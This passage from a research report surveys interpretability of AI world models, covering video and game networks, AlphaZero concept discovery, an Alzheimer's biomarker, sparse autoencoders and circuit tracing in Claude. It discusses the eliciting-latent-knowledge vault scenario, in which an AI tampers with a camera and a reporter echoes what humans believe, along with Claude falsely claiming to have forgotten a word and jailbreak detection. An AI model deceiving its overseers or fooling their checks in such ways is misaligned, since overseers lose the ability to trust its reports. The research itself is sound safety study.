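for each. The impossible video produced more surprise in 98% of pairs from IntPhys, a set of simple animated scenes. On two other sets the figures were 66% and 62%, where guessing would give 50%. V-JEPA did not do significantly better than untrained networks at noticing impossible collisions or objects passing through each other.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test set with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that go out of view. The newer V-JEPA 2 scored 57.5% on it, while people scored 96.4%. So the earlier score of 98% depended partly on how simple the scenes in that test were.

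In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) looked inside two video models, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. Probes for whether an IntPhys video was physically possible did little better than chance in the early layers, then jumped to between 85% and 95% accuracy about a third of the way through V-JEPA 2. A moving object's direction became readable at the same depth, but its speed was readable much earlier.

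A physics engine, like the one in a video game, would store an object's direction once and use it for every calculation. In these models, direction and the judgement of whether something was possible occupied almost unrelated sets of dimensions. Direction was also spread over 40 to 50 dimensions. Changing only one of them left the decoded direction more than 80° from the target, but changing all of them brought it within 0.5°.

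Joseph and colleagues take this as evidence against a compact physics engine. The code was still clearly structured, with neurons tuned to different directions forming a ring that covered the full 360°. Suppressing short-range attention at this depth also damaged both abilities but barely affected the classification of still images. It remains unclear how the models use direction to predict what happens next, because the researchers measured the effect of their edits with a probe and did not test those predictions.

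How much a model appears to know can depend considerably on the choice of probe. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), a linear probe on V-JEPA 2 scored 41% on IntPhys 2, while a probe that could weigh different moments of the video scored 78%. Shuffling the frames cut the higher score by 24 points, so that score depended partly on their order. But a more flexible probe can also compute more of the answer itself instead of reading it from the model.

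Sometimes a probe can't find information because the model doesn't have it. A still image of a ball doesn't show how fast the ball is moving. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) proves that when a V-JEPA-family network is trained to predict a representation of a single next frame, that target can't carry instantaneous velocity. It also confirms this gap in published models.

### Tidy models and patchworks

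When researchers can't read part of a network, that part may contain a tidy model in unfamiliar terms. Othello-GPT's representation of the board seemed nonlinear until someone labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. But the unreadable part may instead be a patchwork of shortcuts, each of which works on the inputs where training rewarded it. Better decoding can reveal a tidy model, but a full description of a patchwork would still be long.

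In Vafa and colleagues' data, a complete map of Manhattan is a list of 9,846 streets. Suppose the turns a network treats as legal also depended on the taxi's last three turns. There are eight possible directions, since streets can also run diagonally, so each of the 4,580 junctions could have up to 512 versions, and a faithful description of the network could need more than 2.3 million entries. The real street map would be a much shorter explanation, but it would leave out the exceptions. For the shortest-route network, it would be right about nearly every ordinary trip but wrong about most trips with one turn in ten replaced, and anyone reading a network for safety would care most about those unusual trips.

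The same-state test can help identify a patchwork, because no single map can explain a network that treats one junction as several. But the test requires knowing the true states, and nobody knows these in an unexplored scientific domain. The tests can also disagree, as they do for Othello, and *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) notes that there is no agreed standard for deciding between them.

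### Would larger networks be more coherent?

Most of these networks are small and were trained narrowly. Larger networks with broader training might replace their shortcuts with a single consistent model, because that model would cover more cases with fewer rules.

*From Word to World* (2025) provides some evidence for this. It reports that language models simulate text-based environments better as data and model size increase. In structured environments, accuracy levelled off at about 20,000 recorded sessions, and models with 1.5 billion weights already captured most of the rules. In more open-ended environments, accuracy kept improving with model size. However, these results measure accuracy one step at a time, and the random Connect Four player shows that this can be high without a coherent world model.

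In chess, training on more games made the network less likely to play an illegal move against an opponent that moved at random, but barely helped against the deliberate adversary. The random opponent provoked an illegal move in 95% of games when the network had trained on 500,000 random games, 85% with 2 million and 67% with 10 million. The adversary's success rates were 99.6%, 99.9% and 97.2%.

In the taxi experiment, the variety of training routes seems to have mattered more than their number. The network trained on routes with simulated traffic had about ten times as many training routes as the shortest-route network and about 17 times as many weights, but scored about the same. The network trained on random routes scored much better, although its training set was also three times as large as the simulated-traffic set.

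Liu and colleagues measured the effect of scale on how well a transformer learns the layout of space. In small experiments with simple waves, the error in the learned map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of position tokens and D is the amount of training data. Doubling V therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. With the orbit network's 7,000 tokens, the gains slowed markedly as the data approached 100 million tokens, and a wider network barely helped. Cutting V to 128 helped a great deal. Their orbit experiments also give a reason to doubt that better prediction will bring simpler laws, because the networks with long histories, which had learned ellipses, predicted more accurately than those that had learned forces.

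Vafa and colleagues tested large language models on puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression precision was only 0.21, meaning that when two sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, it often judged new clues differently depending on which set it had seen. The score rose with model size, from 0.18 to 0.25 in Meta's Llama 3 and from 0.21 to 0.53 in Alibaba's Qwen 1.5, but GPT-4 scored lower than the older GPT-3.5 (0.33). All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores can't show how coherent the much more capable models of 2026 are.

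## Concepts people did not have: AlphaZero and scientific models

Researchers could recognise the board inside Othello-GPT because they already knew what a board was. A network that outperforms every person may rely on concepts nobody has named, and researchers then have no labels to train a probe. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, is a good place to look for such concepts because it learned chess only by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player.

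Much of what AlphaZero learned is familiar to human chess players. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, recovered many human chess concepts from its activations, although it had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025, first released as a preprint in 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract concepts missing from human play and teach them to some of the world's best players.

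### Finding a concept without a label

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. Given a position, the network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. The search uses this output to explore possible moves and replies, and leaves a record of the line of play it selected and the lines it rated lower.

Schut and colleagues used this record in place of human labels. They assumed that a concept is a direction in the network's activations, and that the concept behind a plan should be more strongly present along the preferred line than along a rejected one. They then looked for the list of numbers v with the smallest ‖v‖₁ that satisfies

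v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

Here zₜ⁺ is the activation at the position t moves into the preferred line, zₜ⁻ is the same for the rejected line, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping that sum small pushes most entries to zero, which removes information the concept doesn't need. For plans meant to prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

Suppose activations had only three numbers. The preferred line gives (3, 1, 0) and then (2, 1, 1), while the rejected line gives (1, 1, 1) and then (1, 1.5, 1). Setting v to all zeros would satisfy the inequality trivially, so we require the preferred line to score at least 1 higher each time. Then v = (1, 0, 0) works, with scores of 3 against 1 and 2 against 1. The vector (1, −1, 0) also works, but the method picks (1, 0, 0) because the sizes of its entries add up to 1 rather than 2.

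A vector from a single comparison could easily reflect a quirk of one position, so Schut and colleagues also compared the preferred line with worse lines that branched off from it a few moves later.

The researchers focused on two late layers, 19 and 23. In layer 19, activations from AlphaZero's own games spanned 8,269 dimensions, compared with 7,857 for games between grandmasters. In layer 23, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. The researchers took the extra dimensions as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack, but the number of dimensions is only a rough measure of the number of concepts.

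### Filtering for teachable and new concepts

Many of the vectors stood for known ideas or applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues tested whether each concept could improve a weaker player, an earlier version of AlphaZero saved partway through training. For each concept, they chose the latest version that agreed with the finished program on the best move in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained this version to match the finished program's move probabilities on some of those positions and tested it on the others.

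Seeing any strong play might improve a student, so the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These improved much less than the students trained on concept positions. In the examples the researchers plot, 50 passes through a small set of concept positions improved the student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play training.

This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. The next removed concepts that human games already seemed to contain. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games and, separately, from the main directions in human games:

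novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every number of directions they used. That removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

A positive score doesn't prove that no grandmaster has had the idea, because the measure compares activations in AlphaZero's network, and a player may know an idea that rarely comes up in recorded games. Schut and colleagues also chose starting positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, enough to score about 61% against the weaker, so the disagreements were likely to involve ideas that the program learned late.

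### Teaching four grandmasters

The most important students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. In the first phase, they looked for the best move in about four positions per concept. In the second, they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's calculated lines. In the third, they tried new positions for the same concepts. Schut and colleagues assigned positions to the first and third phases at random and never told the players which concept a position belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

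| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster played bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero instead moves the bishop to g5, where Black can chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats it to e3. This gives Black an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still come out better. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the teaching and two afterwards.

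All four players received the teaching, so the study had no control group. An obvious one would have been grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions, as some of the computer students had. Without that comparison, we can't tell from the scores whether the players learned particular concepts or just learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they think it is less likely with experienced champions, who already look for unusual ideas. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, and with only about four per concept in each phase, random assignment may not have evened out the differences.

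The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error (a measure of how much the average would vary by chance) of 0.12, but the published counts imply a larger error. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles. Any whole-number changes that fit those counts give a standard error of at least 0.3 across the 13 concepts. The average gain is therefore less than three standard errors above zero, not seven as the reported figure implies. The researchers describe the result as a proof of concept, and outsiders can't easily repeat it because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary.

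It is also hard to say what the players learned. Schut and colleagues describe the concept in the bishop puzzle as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, but they warn that this may not capture its depth and that it isn't obvious what the example positions have in common. They also compared the concept with ones that people had already named, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. Knowing these links would not be enough for a reader to apply the concept. The players learned it from examples, so a few experts could use what had been extracted from AlphaZero even though nobody could write it down.

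### A signal for Alzheimer's disease

In science, the new knowledge may be much easier to state. Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried to find out how a model called Pleiades detects Alzheimer's disease from blood (*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, 2026). Another company, Prima Mente, trained the 7-billion-weight model on DNA sequences and on methylation, the chemical tags on DNA that help control which genes are active. To detect Alzheimer's, a classifier used the model's activations on fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood.

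Goodfire expected methylation to be the main signal because earlier research had linked it to the disease. Probes could recover both methylation and the length of each fragment from the activations. Goodfire then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features and estimated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length. Researchers had studied fragment length in cancer, but according to Goodfire, nobody had systematically applied it to Alzheimer's.

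This gave a hypothesis that no longer depended on Pleiades. Goodfire computed seven simple statistics of fragment length in 354 regions of the genome, or 2,478 candidate measurements, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful in data from 81 people. It then built a simple classifier from those 11 and tested it on 25 people from a separate group. Given one person with Alzheimer's and one without, the classifier would score the person with Alzheimer's higher 78% of the time. Classifiers using only methylation or only the types of cell the DNA came from reached about 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Adding methylation and cell types to fragment length raised the figure to 84%. The combined classifier did no better than chance on Parkinson's disease, which suggests that it wasn't just detecting brain disease in general.

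Goodfire ran this test itself, though on an independent group of people. With only 25 people, the 95% confidence interval for fragment length (56% to 95%) overlaps heavily with the one for methylation (29% to 79%). Goodfire also points out that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. On its life sciences page, the company calls the result the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model, which is a strong claim for a result that still needs larger trials.

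Biologists could already define and measure fragment length, and they learned from reading Pleiades that this was the quantity to examine. Reading AlphaZero was supposed to reveal ideas that people had no terms for. Identifying a relevant known quantity is clearly easier than uncovering a new concept, and how often the harder task will arise depends on how similar the concepts of people and machines turn out to be.

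### Will different minds settle on the same concepts?

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, gives a reason to expect a lot of overlap between the concepts of humans and AI systems. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but it affects the rest of a gearbox almost entirely through one number, its angle. Noise washes out the details of the atoms before they affect anything far away. The natural abstraction hypothesis says that most of the world works like this, that human concepts are mostly summaries of this kind, and that many different learning systems will find the same ones. Each of these three claims could fail separately. In a later talk, Wentworth argues that something like the first must often be true for science to work as it does.

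If the hypothesis holds, a sufficiently good model of the world should contain something close to our concepts of trees, cars and people, and interpretability researchers would mainly have to locate them. The many human concepts in AlphaZero support the hypothesis, especially since it never learned from people. But chess is a favourable case, because AlphaZero and human players have the same small board, rules and goal.

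Concepts can differ even between people. Commenters on Wentworth's post pointed to cultures without the number zero, and suggested that a more intelligent system might have equally useful concepts that nobody has invented yet. One commenter described traditional Polynesian sailors, who navigate by imagining a third island and tracking its position against the stars. Some anthropologists thought the island was an emergency refuge, although it sometimes doesn't exist. Their interpretation was sensible but wrong, and someone reading a network could make the same kind of mistake.

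A reply in the same discussion defends the more modest claim that different minds need not use all the same concepts, but natural concepts should be distinct from one another, with no endless series of near-copies in between. People on a tropical island, for example, may never need a concept of snow. The distinctness of concepts would explain how people can learn a word from a few examples. The AlphaZero study fits this claim fairly well, since it found ideas that champions had not been using, and the champions seemed to learn some of them from a handful of positions.

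But the study doesn't show that a player's new idea was the same as AlphaZero's, because the player could have found the right move for a different reason. A better test would ask players to sort a mix of positions by concept, since players with a wrong idea that happened to yield good moves would probably sort them differently. The theory also has gaps. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's programme, formalised the proofs of several of the programme's results but criticised its progress and its relevance to alignment.

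### When a network's concepts don't match ours

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider what would happen if the match were poor. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out a sequence whose predicted picture looks good to people. Some sequences would produce a good picture by tampering with the camera while a thief takes the diamond. To predict that picture correctly, the network has to represent the tampering somewhere in its activations.

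An obvious remedy is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from those activations. People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both do perfectly on such training data:

- The direct translator converts the network's own model into human terms. The network might track what is at every point in space, for example, while people think in terms of "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". The translator would find the diamond's coordinates and work out which description applies.
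- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. When the camera has been fooled, it reports that the diamond is safe.

The translator and the simulator give identical answers in training, so the training data does not favour the translator. If people sometimes make mistakes, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces them. Christiano and colleagues use the term "ontology identification" for finding a translation between the AI's model of the world and the human's. An ontology is the set of things a mind uses to describe the world.

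Their argument requires that the network's model differs from ours and that people can label only the easy cases. They want methods that work in the worst case, so a method fails if they can describe one plausible situation that defeats it. They don't claim that training would usually produce a simulator. Someone who accepts the natural abstraction hypothesis would expect the translation to be short and easy to find, so the two sides disagree partly about how much protection to demand in case it isn't.

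Schut and colleagues avoided part of this problem by taking their concepts from the search's preferences, so there were no human judgements for the vectors to imitate. *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero*, a forum post, connects their work to Christiano and colleagues' problem and mentions an argument by the researcher Collin Burns that methods without human labels should still work on superhuman systems.

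Matching AlphaZero's moves was a reasonable test of learning because AlphaZero plays chess extremely well and wins by the same rules as people. In the vault, the AI's choice of action is itself in doubt, so a guard who had learned to choose the same actions would still not know whether the diamond was there. To find out, the guard would need the AI's information translated into a statement about the diamond. That translation is the harder part, and it was not done for the AlphaZero concepts.

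### Clearer up to human level, then stranger

A third view predicts that the difficulty of interpreting networks will change as they improve. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) gives Evan Hubinger's understanding of the opinions of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. The post includes a curve of how interpretable models are at different levels of strength. Very simple models, such as a straight line fitted to data, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes. Models then become easier to interpret as they acquire cleaner concepts, up to roughly human level. Beyond that, they become harder to interpret again because their concepts, though still clean, are increasingly alien.

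Olah's evidence for the rising part of the curve was that better image classifiers seemed easier to read, such as InceptionV1 compared with the weaker AlexNet. He was guessing about the fall, which matters a great deal for another of his ideas, microscope AI. In microscope AI, people would train a model to predict the world and read its knowledge instead of letting it act. Goodfire used Pleiades in much this way. But people would most like to extract knowledge they don't already have, and if the curve is right, that knowledge is also the hardest to read.

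AlphaZero plays chess far above human level, yet human concepts are still readable in it. The extracted concepts fit better with the fall in readability that Olah expected, since one grandmaster called part of an AlphaZero plan "not natural" and the researchers struggled to put the ideas into words. But one program isn't enough to confirm the shape of the curve, which would require measuring readability in the same way across many networks of different strengths. The report discusses such measurements of scale later.

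*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) looked for a similar change within one network, a 270-million-weight transformer that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper ones. They interpret this as a drift towards alien representations. If so, the drift begins at about the strength where Olah's curve should be near its peak. But accuracy may also fall because the deeper layers drop information no longer needed to choose a move, or store it in a form that the method missed, as happened with the colours in Othello-GPT.

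Hubinger suspects that the final fall only reflects the limits of an unaided human reader, and that a person with AI assistance might keep up. The AlphaZero study tried this on a small scale, using a weaker copy of the program to screen concepts before grandmasters saw them. But the copy had the same architecture as the full program, so concepts it learned easily were not necessarily easy for people. Five of the 13 concepts that reached the grandmasters after this screening produced no improvement.

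## Dictionaries of features and traced circuits in large language models

Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for one chess concept at a time. But a chatbot covers chess, tax law, slang and almost everything else people write about, so nobody could list all its concepts in advance and train a probe for each. Sparse autoencoders could extract millions of features at once, without labels. For several years, much of the field worked on improving them.

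### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns from the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from that list. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe, the strength of feature i is

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

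where eᵢ is a list of learned weights, cᵢ is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The list of strengths is the sparse code, because most of its entries should be zero. The decoder has one direction dᵢ for each feature and adds them up in proportion to their strengths:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts the weights and constants to make this loss as small as possible:

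loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on active features, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild x from thousands of features that mean nothing individually.

Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the dictionary has three features: "Texas" with direction (1, 0), "capital city" with (−0.6, 0.8) and "poetry" with (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, the constants are zero and λ is 0.1. A text about Texas produces x = (2, 0). The encoder computes 2, −1.2 and −1.2, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero, giving the code (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns (2, 0), which equals x, so the loss is the penalty alone, 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

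Suppose a text about the capital of Texas has "Texas" at strength 2 and "capital city" at strength 1. Their directions add up to x = (1.4, 0.8). The encoder computes 1.4, −0.2 and −1.48, so the code is (1.4, 0, 0), and "capital city" is missing from it. The loss is 0.64 + 0.14 = 0.78. The correct code, (2, 1, 0), would have a loss of 0.3, but this encoder can't compute it in a single step.

The penalty causes a smaller error even in the easy case. Lowering "Texas" from 2 to 1.95 reduces the loss from 0.2 to 0.1975, so training favours codes that slightly understate each feature.

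To label a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly, or ask a language model to do so.

### The dictionary of Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic first used this method on a one-layer transformer. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. They trained three dictionaries, the largest with 33,554,432 features, on activations from the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

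Many features had a recognisable meaning. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and photographs, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. When Anthropic amplified it, the model brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations. Amplifying another feature, which responded to insecure code, made the model write a program with a memory bug.

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei cites over 30 million features from this work and estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. At a billion, the dictionary would cover about 3% of them. The true share is probably lower, because about 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. That leaves about 12 million active features, or just over 1% of a billion. In the smallest dictionary, only 2% of features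 were inactive, so making the dictionary 32 times larger produced only about 11 times as many active features.

A list of active features also doesn't show which ones matter for an answer. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to complete a sentence with the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball (Sacramento). They removed features one at a time and measured the effect on this answer. The five features with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. But the California feature was the 97th most active, and only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked.

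### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the steps between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. They used the method from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues), which builds a more readable stand-in for the model by replacing its multi-layer perceptrons with a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses a large dictionary of features, few of which are active at once, but it learns to reproduce what the perceptrons compute instead of rebuilding an activation. Haiku's transcoder had 30 million features across all layers.

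The stand-in does not explain attention. For each prompt, it reuses the original model's attention patterns and holds them fixed. The researchers also add "error nodes" to make up the difference wherever the transcoder gets an activation wrong, but nobody can interpret these nodes.

The researchers then draw an attribution graph for the prompt. Most of its nodes are active features, and its arrows show how strongly each node raises or lowers the activity of later features and the scores of possible answers. The researchers remove the nodes and arrows that contribute little, and group features with similar meanings by hand.

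One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The graph showed two steps, which suggests that Haiku did not simply recall the answer from a similar sentence it had memorised. First, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while "capital" features activated a group of features that promotes naming a capital. The "Texas" features and this group then both promoted "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut to the answer.

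Because the graph describes the stand-in, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing activations in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected the features for naming a capital, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku gave answers that weren't capitals.

The most convincing test replaced the middle step. The researchers found "California" features by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and switched on the "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". We would not expect this if Haiku had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Some swaps with places that aren't US states also worked, but they needed a stronger intervention.

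This goes further than decoding geography with a probe, because it shows how the model uses a fact to reach an answer. But a graph of one prompt covers only one path through Haiku's knowledge of places, so it can't rule out contradictions elsewhere, like those in the taxi networks' map of Manhattan.

Attribution graphs can also show what a model is about to write. Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line. Suppressing these features and switching on one for "green" changed the probabilities for the last word, but only when the researchers made the edit at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the others, Haiku may not have planned, or the transcoder may have missed the features.

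### How often tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from these successes, and even there the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some of the tests are also weaker than they look. The researchers edit features up to a chosen layer and hold activations before that layer at the values set by the edit. Features in those early layers therefore have to respond as the graph predicts, even if the graph is wrong. Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's output the best evidence, so the answer "Sacramento" is stronger evidence than the drop in "Texas".

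In 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and that he expected there to be millions. Other researchers have since tried to automate the work. According to *ADAG* (2026), very similar two-step circuitry appears in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, so the Dallas result isn't peculiar to Claude. People had interpreted the Llama graphs by hand too, and *ADAG* automates grouping and describing their parts. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a language model to write four or five variants of a prompt, changing places or other details, to help interpret graphs from Google's small Gemma-2-2B. Automation reduces the work of interpreting a graph, but it can't recover what the transcoder left in the error nodes.

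### Losing to a simple probe

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once aimed mainly to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and study the basic science behind them. In 2025, it lowered the priority of this research.

There is no list of a network's true features to check a dictionary against, so Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues looked for a practical task on which a good dictionary should help. They chose detecting harmful requests to a 9-billion-weight Gemma model. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources.

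The test was meant to be hard. It included kinds of jailbreaks (wordings that trick a model into complying) that the classifiers had not seen in training, and harmless requests containing harmful text, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. Smith and colleagues expected a classifier that used only a few meaningful features to ignore accidental patterns and perform better on new material.

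Ordinary linear probes on the full activations classified prompts almost perfectly, even those unlike the training examples. A classifier using a single feature from the autoencoder couldn't fit even the training examples. One using about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but was clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

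Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions. These probes did significantly worse on new prompts than probes trained on the original activations. The autoencoder had apparently discarded information the probes needed, as happened with "capital city" in the small example above.

Researchers report other persistent faults in these dictionaries. Weak activations of a feature often don't fit its label, and some features are affected by absorption, in which a specific feature takes over cases that belong to a general one. For example, a feature for US states might not activate on Texas because a "Texas" feature already covers it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also lists duplicate features and instability between training runs. If a dictionary recorded the network's own concepts, one would expect a second run with different random starting weights to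 find the same ones.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that probes built on autoencoder features did worse on average than ordinary linear probes. In a blog post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that promising results for sparse autoencoders kept disappearing when they tried hard to find a simpler method that worked well. Two researchers worked on both this paper and the DeepMind study, so the results aren't fully independent. But Smith and colleagues also cite disappointing results from other researchers who used autoencoders to steer models or remove knowledge from them.

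The team concluded that sparse autoencoders and related methods, including transcoders, were unlikely to transform interpretability soon, and turned to other problems. They left open whether the faults could be fixed, and noted that a newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, had substantially reduced absorption. Their experiment doesn't show whether the autoencoder missed a concept, because the network may have no single concept of harmful intent. In that case, the probe may have combined many other concepts.

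### Finding what nobody was looking for

A linear probe needs labelled examples, and the DeepMind team had thousands of them. The main defence of sparse autoencoders is that they can reveal something nobody knew to label. Templeton and colleagues argue that the expense of training a dictionary comes only once, and that a researcher can then often find relevant features with one or a few prompts.

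*Scaling Monosemanticity* describes an experiment in which the researchers asked Claude to forget a word. Claude claimed to have done so, although a transformer can't erase part of a conversation that is still in its input. The researchers found that one of the active features represented internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they amplified it, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't really forget. They write that they might not have predicted that this feature would be active, so they would have had little reason to train a probe for it.

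They also point out that using an autoencoder would not have required assuming that Othello-GPT labels discs black or white. But the autoencoder that Huben and colleagues tried on Othello-GPT failed to recover most of the board, so working without human labels does not guarantee finding the right concepts.

Goodfire's work on Alzheimer's disease is a better example, because the autoencoder pointed to fragment length when the company had expected methylation. Smith and colleagues also used autoencoder features for discovery, finding accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as whether they ended in brackets. They removed these differences before comparing the classifiers, which may have helped the linear probes too. They concede that simpler methods might have found the same problems eventually.

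A dictionary with many gaps can still supply good leads, but it can't rule out a hidden fault. If no feature for deception is active, the network may not be representing deception, or the dictionary may lack that feature.

### Who did what to whom

A list of active features also leaves out how those features relate to each other. If a network represented "cats chase dogs" by adding one direction for each word, "dogs chase cats" would produce the same activation. A model of this event needs to represent which animal is chasing the other.

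McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, a preprint from August, tested whether networks solve this problem by pairing each item with a role. Their method, DISCOVER, tries to approximate an activation as

x ≈ W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is a list of numbers for an item and rᵢ is a list for its role. The symbol ⊗ multiplies every number in the first list by every number in the second, which gives a grid. W and b turn the sum of these grids into an activation of the right size.

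For example, let cats be (1, 0) and dogs (0, 1), and let subject be (1, 0) and object (0, 1). If we leave out the verb, the two sentences give different grids:

| | Cats chase dogs: subject | Cats chase dogs: object | Dogs chase cats: subject | Dogs chase cats: object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dogs | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The researchers choose the possible roles and DISCOVER learns the numbers. They applied it most extensively to GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights, on six tasks involving arithmetic, logic, code and English grammar. They replaced the model's activations for the varying part of each input with DISCOVER's approximations across all 25 layers. With roles designed for each task, the model's average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its original level.

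They then edited individual parts. To move "polite" in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they used

x′ = x − T(polite, object adjective) + T(polite, subject adjective)

where T is the contribution that DISCOVER predicts for an item in a role. When the edit works, the model responds as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Edits that moved adjectives in this way produced the expected answer 98% of the time, and edits that moved whole prepositional phrases did so 89% of the time. In arithmetic, the researchers could change the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, which should turn the answer from −14 into −34. Across 31 types of edit, the model gave the expected answer in 90.3% of cases on average.

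The researchers could usually change an item almost as well by editing only that token's activations, but changing its role worked much less well unless they also edited the activations of later tokens. GPT-OSS therefore seems to spread information about sentence structure over many tokens, so a researcher who examined one token at a time could easily miss it.

McCoy and colleagues also checked that the pairs weren't just separate features such as "scientist as subject". They trained DISCOVER on activations from other models, leaving out certain pairs, then tested it on inputs containing those pairs. It usually did much better than it could have if each pair had its own unrelated code.

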